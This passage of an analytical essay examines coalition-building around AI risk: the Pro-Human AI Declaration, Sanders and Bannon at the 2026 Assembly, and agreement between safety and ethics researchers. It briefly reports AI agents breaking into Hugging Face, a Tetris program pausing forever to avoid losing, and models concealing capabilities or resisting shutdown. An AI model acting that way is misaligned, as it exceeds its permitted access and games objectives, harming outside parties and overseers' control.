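Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *Keep the Coalition Large* in response to people who wanted the movement to oppose AI in general because that message would be simpler. They argue that a coalition would not survive if members refused to work with anyone who disagreed about AI art or drones, or had to agree on a long list of loosely related questions before starting. They encourage people to campaign on those questions, but separately, because "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity."

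This argument is strongest when applied to governments. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that works internationally, and other countries would not readily accept an American wish list. Chinese officials might one day agree to limit the most powerful systems, but they would be very unlikely to sign a text that protects free speech and religious practice from AI, as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does.

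Within one country, the argument depends more on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, no victory on data privacy could make up for losing a useful ally. But a parent who puts the risk at 1 per cent, and whose child has become attached to a chatbot, has no obvious reason to postpone demands about chatbots.

Most of the public seems closer to the parent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its AI concerns, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes similar figures from the pollster David Shor. In September 2026, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could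 threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them.

A campaign about survival alone can still win over influential people. Zvi credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with convincing Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, that AI threatens human existence. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he arranged to meet one member of Congress that September, about six came. Zvi shares Yudkowsky and Soares's concerns, and events also helped their campaign. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a public warning.

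Advocates who want to keep human survival separate from other demands could try to win other groups' support by trading favours. They would turn out for a child-safety bill, and a parents' group would later turn out for a ban on superintelligence, without either endorsing the other's demand. But whoever helps first has to trust the other to return the favour, whereas a joint text lets both commit publicly on the same day.

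### Ninety people in New Orleans

In January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else would be there. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives and activists who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Nguyen places the meeting in early January, but the resulting declaration is dated 26 to 28 January. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had sent the invitations after a trial run in Manhattan.

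One guest was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*. He told Nguyen he was surprised at how quickly people agreed. They thought that AI should not have sole control of lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI systems should not become legal persons. About 94 per cent of the 90 people present approved of even the least popular position in the declaration.

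Nobody from the AI industry attended. In 2017 the same institute had drawn up 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving industry out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At other events she had seen corporate interests dominate because of the companies' size and money. Their absence must also have made it easier to agree on some of the demands, such as criminal penalties for executives, which executives would have been unlikely to approve.

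Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped to draft the text. She told Nguyen that the union could push for child safety on its own, but would put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She expected lawmakers to start getting nervous if the union acted with other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the other side of politics.

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Its press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among the labour endorsers. The institute had at first claimed that the AFL-CIO itself, the largest American union federation, was an endorser, and had to correct this. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the president of the National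 Association of Evangelicals also signed, as did two left-wing groups, Public Citizen and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Institute for Family Studies was the most clearly conservative organisation on the list. The best-known conservatives, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, signed as individuals.

### What the principles cover

TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* puts the number of principles at 34, but the published text contains 33. They fall under five themes. The table sorts them by whether they relate to catastrophe, though some could go in either column.

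| Theme | Principles that bear on catastrophe | Principles that answer other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge (7) | Human control; power to override AI; no race to superintelligence; off-switches; no self-replicating or shutdown-resisting designs; independent oversight of highly autonomous systems | Honesty about what systems can do |
| Avoiding concentration of power (6) | No irreversible loss of society's options | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions; useful products; democratic support for major changes |
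| Protecting the human experience (7) | None | Family and community; child protection; healthy development; mental-health tests for chatbots; labels on AI content; no false identities; no addictive design |
| Human agency and liberty (6) | None | No legal personhood; trustworthiness; civil liberties; control of personal data; psychological privacy; no enfeeblement of users |
| Responsibility of AI companies (7) | Criminal penalties for executives, which also cover harm to children; independent safety standards | No use of AI to escape liability; developer liability; no undue influence over rules; traceable failures; professional duties for AI in law, medicine and similar fields |

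By a fairly generous count, nine of the declaration's principles are about catastrophe and 24 are about other things. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. A teacher could read it all and think it was mainly about children, jobs and corporate power, and that it also made some sensible points about off-switches.

The declaration also includes the October 2025 demand, as the third principle under its first theme, but with one word changed. The earlier statement required a consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, while the declaration requires a consensus that it "can" be. This is a weaker requirement, because companies that can develop superintelligence safely could still choose to develop it unsafely.

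Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would have trouble signing. Transhumanists would object to the preamble, which attacks an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, because they want to alter it themselves. Anyone who shares Ord's openness to digital heirs would also hesitate to rule out AI personhood permanently. A libertarian might fear superintelligence but still reject the demand for shared prosperity.

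The organisers reduced this problem by asking signatories to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The campaign group Ekō made signing even easier for the general public. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, seeks a million names in support of the declaration, but its pledge mentions only the five themes, so someone who supports all five may sign without learning that they disagree with principle 21.

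### What a long list costs and what it brings

A long list of principles can put off many potential allies even if nearly all of them accept any given item. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 33 principles is acceptable to 99 per cent of the groups that organisers approach, and that a group's opinion of one principle is independent of its opinion of the others. About 72 per cent of the groups (0.99^33) could then accept the whole list. If each principle were acceptable to 97 per cent, only about 37 per cent (0.97^33) could.

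Real objections are correlated, which helps the organisers. A libertarian who dislikes one economic demand, for example, will probably dislike the next. If the same 3 per cent of groups objected to every principle, the other 97 per cent could accept the whole list. At the opposite extreme, if no group objected to more than one of the 33 principles, the objectors would add up to 33 × 3 = 99 per cent, and almost nobody could sign. The popularity of each principle is therefore a very poor guide to the popularity of the whole list.

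This is a reason for caution about the institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters, published on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Hardin reports 83 per cent support for keeping humanity in control of AI, and Nguyen reports 69 per cent for even the least popular principles, those against monopolies and concentrated control. But at most 69 per cent of these voters can have supported every principle, and the share may be far lower. The 94 per cent approval in New Orleans has a different weakness, because the organisers had chosen who attended.

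The calculation so far counts the groups that a demand drives away, but not those that join only because of it, such as a parents' organisation that signs for the principles on children and accepts the rest. To include them, suppose that organisers approach 100 groups, with all numbers again invented. Only 20 care enough about superintelligence to sign anything on that subject alone, but 80 care about something in the package. Assume also that caring about one demand is unrelated to objecting to another.

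| Share of groups that accept each demand | Groups that sign the single demand | Groups that accept all 33 demands | Groups that sign the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 72 | 57 |
| 97% | 19 | 37 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 18 | 15 |

If each demand is acceptable to 97 per cent of groups, the package puts off 63 groups but still attracts ten more signatures than the single demand, because most of the groups that could have signed the single demand had no reason to do so. At 95 per cent, the package attracts fewer signatures than the single demand. On these assumptions, the two designs attract the same number at about 96 per cent.

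Organisers can apply the same reasoning to each demand, adding it only if it brings in more support than it drives away. Child protection would probably pass this test easily. But the number of groups is a crude measure of support. If a bill needs votes from both parties, gaining five more progressive groups doesn't make up for losing the last two conservative ones.

The table also doesn't show how strongly the extra signatories support the ban. Groups that signed to protect children are like the union that backs a pause bill for its job protection. Legislators could win those groups over with a child-safety law that leaves out the ban.

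The lists of signatories offer limited evidence on whether to ask allies to sign one demand or many. Bannon, Beck, Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson and the former national security adviser Susan Rice signed both the 2025 statement and the declaration, so the extra demands evidently did not deter them. The statement is known mainly for its individual signatories. The declaration brought in organisations with members and staff, and its website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, displays the logos of 42. But the institute had spent the months between the two documents meeting those organisations and asking for their help, and the teachers might have signed a single sentence if Tegmark had put as much effort into persuading them.

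### Joint texts and joint organisations

Groups can sign a declaration together and keep disagreeing, but sharing an organisation is harder. In March 2026, Humans First held a meeting in a New York church hall to show that AI was too important for party politics. Allen represented the MAGA side, and one of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, which opposed Trump. Exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, Humans First announced that it was rebranding as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with an America First policy on AI, led by a Tea Party veteran.

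The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a standing organisation whose name is easily confused with the declaration's, has kept a wide membership. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, many of them research institutes, foundations and think tanks. The coalition partly overlaps with the declaration. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, whose institute endorsed the declaration.

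The coalition's members have divided up work instead of signing a list of demands. Some coordinate policy across states and countries, and others design AI systems that they consider safe and fair, test campaign messages, or work with governments outside the United States and China. A foundation that wants to build alternative AI systems does not need an opinion on criminal penalties for executives. This arrangement avoids most of the loss in the toy calculation, since few members have to agree on any one thing. For the same reason, membership is weak evidence that an organisation would support a ban on superintelligence.

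### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The declaration's supporters could show what they agreed on at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Senators and representatives from both parties spoke, as did Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Curi (2026) had announced in *Scoop* that Coxon would speak too. Most of the attention went to Sanders and Bannon, who spoke one after the other.

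Sanders and Bannon agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington has been too slow, and both blamed powerful companies. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports Bannon's promise that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore", and Sanders has used the word "oligarchs" for years. Bannon went further and accused the companies of exploiting the crisis to build a cartel. Hostility to these companies was a good deal of what the two men shared, and a text limited to survival would have left it out.

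They had much less in common on remedies. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, and he and Casar were about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. He also called for binding international rules and urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, at their summit the following week. Bannon thought Congress would take too long. Scripps News reports that he wanted the president to act alone and wanted his own supporters to press Trump to do so. He would first cut China off from American chips and technology, and only then turn to regulation at home.

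A law and an executive order can go together, since a president might stop the most dangerous projects at once and leave Congress to write permanent rules. But relying on Trump was a strange idea to Sanders, who had just called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Relying on an executive order is also hard to reconcile with a principle Bannon had endorsed, that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and should not come by government decree.

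The disagreement about China is harder to resolve. A treaty needs Xi's signature, and he is less likely to give it during a blockade. Someone who distrusts Beijing as much as Bannon does may expect a treaty to restrain only the American side, which was the security official's objection to a pause. The declaration does not help resolve this, because none of its 33 principles mentions treaties, China or any other country. It also leaves open whether Congress or the president should act first.

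Sanders and Bannon disagreed about how to stop superintelligence, the one subject that Yudkowsky and Soares would have kept, and not about extra items such as data rights or faith communities. A shorter text would therefore not have brought the two men closer. However, the Assembly is a weak test of whether a longer list puts allies off, because anyone it had put off was unlikely to be on the stage.

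### What the allies did next

The day after the Assembly, a group of organisations wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, makes three demands: that the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent evaluators test the most advanced models, and that states keep the right to pass stricter laws than the federal ones. The signatories describe these as the minimum they would expect. They call whistleblower protection and further safety rules for children's chatbots important but leave them aside.

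Six months after joining a declaration mostly about other concerns, several of its endorsers, including the Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause and Public Citizen, signed the short letter, which states that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The Institute for Family Studies signed even though new rules for children were not among the demands. This is better evidence for the package than anything Sanders and Bannon did. Perhaps working together had changed some minds. But the letter opens with the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, which might have persuaded the same groups without any declaration.

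Groups can also agree on three demands far more easily than on 33. If 97 per cent of groups can accept each one, and opinions are again independent, 91 per cent can accept all three. The letter is also more specific than the declaration. A senator can write a bill that sets federal standards and leaves room for stricter state laws.

In November more than 50 advocacy groups sent another joint letter, which set three conditions for chairing an important committee in the new Congress: supporting binding rules, protecting state laws and refusing money from the technology industry's political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). This time the groups wrote only to the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. Democrats had just won both houses, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues,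 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would therefore be choosing the chairs, and a conservative ally has little influence over that choice.

Sanders and Bannon do not appear to have taken any joint step by early December. Sanders did gain support from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). American presidents often use national emergencies to act without Congress, much as Bannon had proposed, but Sanders demanded immediate action from Congress and planned to reintroduce his bill in January.

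## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the left-wing Public Citizen both signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They could easily want independent tests of AI models for different reasons, and could campaign together for years without discussing those reasons. AI safety advocates have found such agreement especially hard to reach with AI ethics researchers, even though these researchers criticise the same companies and often want similar rules. Many ethics researchers see talk of extinction as part of the problem.

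### Two ideas of agreement

People reach an incompletely theorized agreement when they agree on what to do but disagree about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes this as a strategy that works well in law. People agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, and offer nothing more abstract than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges with different theories of free speech can still agree that a city may not ban a certain march.

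Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that people can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "equality under the law", while disagreeing about particular cases. He thinks people need to agree on abstractions to write a constitution and on particulars to live under it. A campaign trying to get a law passed this year mostly needs agreement on particulars.

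In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy can stay stable for generations when its citizens will never share one religion or philosophy. His answer was a set of principles of justice for society's main institutions that does not depend on any one of these doctrines, but that followers of each can affirm as morally right. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it suits them. People often use "overlapping consensus" more loosely, for any conclusion that several moral views support.

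Rawls gives Thomas Hobbes as an example of someone who settled for less. Hobbes lived in a society divided by religion and appealed to people's fear of death because he saw no other common ground. A campaign that appeals only to survival does much the same, and Rawls would expect the resulting alliance to be fragile. But he was thinking about constitutions, which have to last much longer than a campaign for one law.

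Suppose a bill would require developers to let outside auditors test a powerful AI model before its release. An ethics researcher hopes the auditors will catch a model that discriminates against Black job applicants, while a safety advocate hopes they will catch one that conceals what it can do. Both can support the bill on the narrow ground that companies should not be left to evaluate their own models. This is an incompletely theorized agreement because neither has to say which failures matter most or why.

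An overlapping consensus would need a shared principle, perhaps that anyone who exposes the public to serious risk must answer to the public for it. The researcher might accept this because she believes in equality, the advocate because he wants to protect present and future lives, and a pastor because she believes people hold the world in trust. Each would have a moral reason to keep the audits going even when they were inconvenient. A company that accepted audits only to avoid a ban would have no such reason and might well stop cooperating once a ban looked unlikely.

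If the auditors have the resources to test for discrimination or for concealed abilities, but not both, the narrow reason does not help them choose, because companies should not assess themselves on either subject. The shared principle helps a little more, since it implies that the people who bear the risks should have a say in the choice, but it does not rank the risks. It also takes longer to agree on, and a campaign may not have the time.

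### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Developers could keep working on existing systems, with the aim of making them more accurate and transparent, as Fortune (2023) reported. In a passage reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter asks whether humanity should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation.

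In support, the signatories cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title compares language models to parrots because they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Its listed authors, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded. They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

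However, the two groups wanted many of the same things:

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, with credit to the 2021 paper |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits of safety rules | Disclosure of training data and model design |
| Harm caused by AI | Legal liability | Builders answer for what their products put out |
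| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | The same, but not academics who depend on industry money either |
| More powerful systems | A pause of at least six months | No such demand |
| Workers | Little beyond a concern about lost jobs | Rules against exploitative labour practices |

The two groups could quite easily have signed a joint text on the first four rows if neither had insisted on including its reasons. They disagreed mainly about those reasons and about whose warnings deserved attention.

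Gebru and her colleagues said the letter ignored three present harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. Their criticism was too harsh, since the signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda. The reply's best argument is that people who think of a chatbot as a powerful mind trust it too readily and blame it for what a company did. The race to build ever larger systems is likewise a set of business decisions made for profit, which regulation can change. The signatories had written that society would need time to "adapt" to AI. Gebru and her colleagues replied that companies should build machines that work for people, and that those most affected, such as gig workers and artists, should have a say.

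The best argument for the letter is that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Regulators can withdraw a biased hiring program and make the company pay, though the applicants may never get back what they lost. Nobody can do either after extinction, so a government that waits for documented harm will wait too long. People can accept this argument without thinking chatbots have minds or being longtermists. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, for example, counts only the lives of present-day Americans.

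The reply called the dangers "hypothetical" and "imaginary", which was easier to say in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the letter. The break-in was very far from extinction, but it was an actual case of agents doing damage outside the company's control. Gebru and her colleagues could fairly add that OpenAI chose to build and run those agents and should answer for them.

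No laboratory paused during the six months. Afterward, the Future of Life Institute said the letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It reported more than 30,000 signatures and pointed to hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. The hearings and the draft came after the letter, but politicians were already paying attention because of ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, described the signatures as evidence of growing concern about an unregulated race between developers. The reply had also criticized that race.

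### Does talk of extinction serve AI companies?

Mitchell said that the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, the institute. Critics have made the same charge against the companies that build AI. A company that warns that its technology might end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Legislators who are busy with imagined future machines may also not regulate today's products. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, which is consistent with the charge.

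The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI, which had the most powerful model, while its competitors caught up. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter was probably not both a good advertisement for OpenAI and a plot to take away its lead. A better way to judge people's motives is to see whether they support a measure that would go against their own interests. The company heads signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the 2025 call for a prohibition. The charge of self-interest is therefore plausible against executives, but much weaker against scientists and campaigners who want those executives to stop. A warning may also be true even if a company gains from it.

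Critics also say that extinction warnings distract from present harms, though later experiments found little sign of this among the public. An ethics researcher may still reasonably make support for rules that bind companies now a condition of working with safety advocates.

### Stix and Maas's proposal

Two years before the quarrel, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested in *Bridging the Gap* that people who worry about AI's near-term harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers could use Sunstein's idea to work together on policy. They think it suits questions on which people need to act soon but are unlikely to settle their theoretical differences in time.

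Some of these differences are about how likely a danger must be before a government should act, and about what counts as evidence that it is likely. For example, the system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing might show on a small scale how a much more capable system could fail, or it might just be a badly designed program.

Stix and Maas pay more attention to practical disagreements about what policy can achieve today. Someone who expects far larger changes later may think present harms hardly matter in the long run, but Stix and Maas answer that these harms can leave society less able to cope with those changes. Others may think future AI will be so different that rules written now will be useless. Stix and Maas doubt that many people hold this view firmly and expect well-designed rules to last longer than it implies.

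They also offer historical examples. A public dispute over nanotechnology in 2003 reduced a complicated field to a caricature and, they argue, deprived its researchers of a chance to influence policy. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The Asilomar example is of limited help because the biologists were making rules for their own laboratories, whereas AI safety advocates and ethics researchers mostly want to restrain other people's laboratories.

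Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for joint work:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Some people fear fraud and disinformation, and others fear the open release of very advanced systems.
- International rules on military AI, on which people from both camps had already worked together for years.
- Protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle both present and future problems badly.
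- Limits on systems that secretly shape what people see and want. For some this is a question of privacy and commercial surveillance. Others fear that one generation could use such technology to fix its own values in place forever.

These are sensible subjects, and the proposal is easiest to accept here because the two groups disagree least about them. But work on them would not directly limit the power of the systems companies may build, which was the pause letter's main demand.

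Stix and Maas warn that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because people who have not discussed their reasons do not know where their agreement ends. Agreement on the auditing bill could break down in this way. Suppose the auditors discover that a model gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The safety advocate wants the details kept secret, but the ethics researcher supported audits so that the public could read the results. Neither has gone back on the deal, because they never discussed publication.

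Stix and Maas also describe these agreements as a stopgap. Two groups that hurry to agree on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. A careless agreement may also contain only a vague principle, such as that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas call this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since the groups stop arguing about their differences but get no usable policy. They advise staying close to specific measures, such as a certification scheme that names the tests a product has to pass.

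### One cause, but not always one remedy

Some advocates make a more ambitious case for an alliance. They argue that both groups face the same cause of harm, a few AI companies that can make decisions for everyone and answer to nobody, because AI can hurt people only if somebody builds and deploys it. They say these companies are using grand promises about the future to hide the damage their systems do if those systems are stochastic parrots, and are risking everyone's lives if superintelligence is close. They conclude that in either case both groups should want to slow research, counter the hype and bring the companies under public control.

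This requires more agreement than Stix and Maas call for, because the allies have to share a diagnosis as well as a measure. It could also bring them closer to Rawls's overlapping consensus, since both sides can object to unaccountable power on moral grounds. But a safety researcher who works at Anthropic and thinks the company does more good than harm would find that diagnosis harder to accept than a bill on audits.

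Groups harmed by the same source may not agree on a remedy. For example, a factory might poison a river and underpay its workers. Anglers and the workers' union would both object to the owner's conduct, but a filter would not raise wages, and closing the factory would help the fish while putting the workers out of work.

In AI policy, too, a measure can serve one aim, such as spreading power or making AI safer, without serving the other. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power more widely, but it might also leave more companies racing each other, which is what safety advocates fear. A strict licensing system could stop careless developers from running dangerous projects, but it could also protect the few large companies that could afford a licence from competition. A single public project would answer to voters, at least in a democracy, but its engineers could still lose control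 of what they built. Other measures serve both aims. Companies that have to pay for the harm they cause have less freedom to ignore the public and more reason to be careful. A pause on larger systems would probably also slow the growth of the companies' power, though it would do little for people whom existing systems have already treated unfairly.

The problems do not always have a common cause either. Stix and Maas's own examples of discrimination include an algorithm the British government used to sort visa applications. Controls on the leading AI companies would not have protected those applicants.

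### What the research papers show

Two recent studies measure how far apart the research fields are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped co-authorship among people who had written at least two of them. Their main finding was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

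If authors had chosen partners regardless of field, about half of collaborations would have been within a field, so 83.1 per cent looks high. But part of the gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by their papers, and co-authors share papers, so two people who have only ever written together will always land in the same field. The 83.1 per cent also appears to assume that every author belongs to one field or the other, because it follows from the separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which makes 491 out of 591 within a field. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, just over half, had papers that matched keywords from both fields, although some of them may hardly have crossed over, because a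 single keyword was enough.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so almost any split of this network would look equally fragile. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

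In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from research laboratories because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. A language model then scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was unavailable.

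| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: both concerns side by side, with little debate | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: joint work that keeps disagreements in view | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: an attempt to discredit it | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

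Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field. But such attacks were rare in both fields, so the 2023 quarrel gives a misleading picture of everyday research. Most researchers write about something else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, which seems unfair to someone who wrote about a narrow technical problem and had no reason to mention the other field.

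The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final check was not independent. The study covers formal papers, and people may campaign together without ever writing a paper together, as some did at a joint protest in London.

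### Shared problems and reasons to stay separate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study systems whose decisions nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data, malicious use and weak regulation. Both also try to work out what people value and how to make AI act accordingly. They often study the same problem for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that a rejected applicant can challenge a decision, while a safety researcher may want one to check that a system is not planning something its developers would forbid.

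Audits are part of this shared ground. Ethics researchers have developed ways to detect bias and document how a model was made, and safety researchers have developed structured assessments of whether a system is safe enough to use. Yet among the papers that bridge the fields, 13 of 38 from safety discuss public oversight and its enforcement, compared with one of 21 from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see an opportunity for joint work here. They see another in the race between developers, because papers from both fields largely agree that competition undermines precautions.

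However, some of the fields' aims conflict. One paper in the collection notes that methods for reducing toxic speech can make a language model more biased against marginalised groups. Two auditors who agree that a chatbot should not insult people could therefore still disagree about whether a fix had improved it.

The papers also disagree about open models, which anyone can download and change. Openness takes power away from a few companies, which should appeal to anyone who blames those companies for most of AI's harms. But criminals can download the models too, and the developer cannot recall a model once it is released. People who agree about corporate power can therefore still want opposite rules for open models.

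Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to become one "unified" discipline, with shared benchmarks and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to work on shared problems, but they doubt that merging the communities or their philosophies is always possible or desirable. The fields have different priorities and funding sources, and a forced synthesis might dilute their separate lines of inquiry. Some disagreements also reflect real differences in values, and smoothing them over would produce a false consensus. Even hostile criticism can be useful when it reveals whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, or how funding shapes its priorities.

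Stix and Maas did not want a merger either. To form a coalition for independent audits, the two groups need only agree on who will test a model, what the tests will cover and who will see the results. The coalition may get better tests if the groups stay separate, because an auditor who has spent years on discrimination will look for failures that a specialist in loss of control might miss.

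## Fitting the argument to the audience

Allies can support the same measure for different reasons. An advocate who wants a pastor and a shop steward to back the same bill on AI testing will probably have to make a different argument to each. One way to do this is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds.

### How moral reframing works

Take a bill that would require independent tests of powerful AI models before release, and suppose an advocate wants the support of a conservative congregation in Texas. She would go through three steps:

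1. Identify a value the audience holds. Many people in the congregation believe that parents should decide what shapes their children, and that companies should not. The advocate may care more about the distant future, but she doesn't need to start there.
2. Show how the measure serves that value. A company that tests its own chatbot may release one that encourages children to confide in it instead of their parents, and the parents will be the last to know. An outside tester could catch this first.
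3. Choose a speaker the audience trusts. A mother from the same church would probably do better than a researcher from Berkeley, even with the same script.

The argument also has to be true of the actual bill. If the testers would check only whether an AI helps people make weapons, the bill would do nothing for these parents.

Few people appeal to their audience's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered the successful ones a chance to win $50. Only 9 per cent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, such as loyalty and respect for authority. About a third contradicted those values, for instance by telling religious readers that their faith should play no part in the law. Similarly, of 84 conservatives who tried to persuade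 liberals to make English the official language, only 8 per cent appealed to liberal values.

In another of their experiments, 261 people from a pool of university alumni each read one of three short articles. One argued that same-sex couples deserve equal treatment, another argued that they are proud and patriotic Americans, and the third was about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic article scored 0.58 points higher on a five-point scale of support for same-sex marriage than those who read the equality article (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.98). Conservatives who read the equality article were no more supportive than those who read about skiing.

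That is a big difference for 280 words to make, but the "conservatives" were only mildly conservative. The estimate is for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, or about 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. It is weak evidence of how a committed opponent would react.

### Later tests of the idea

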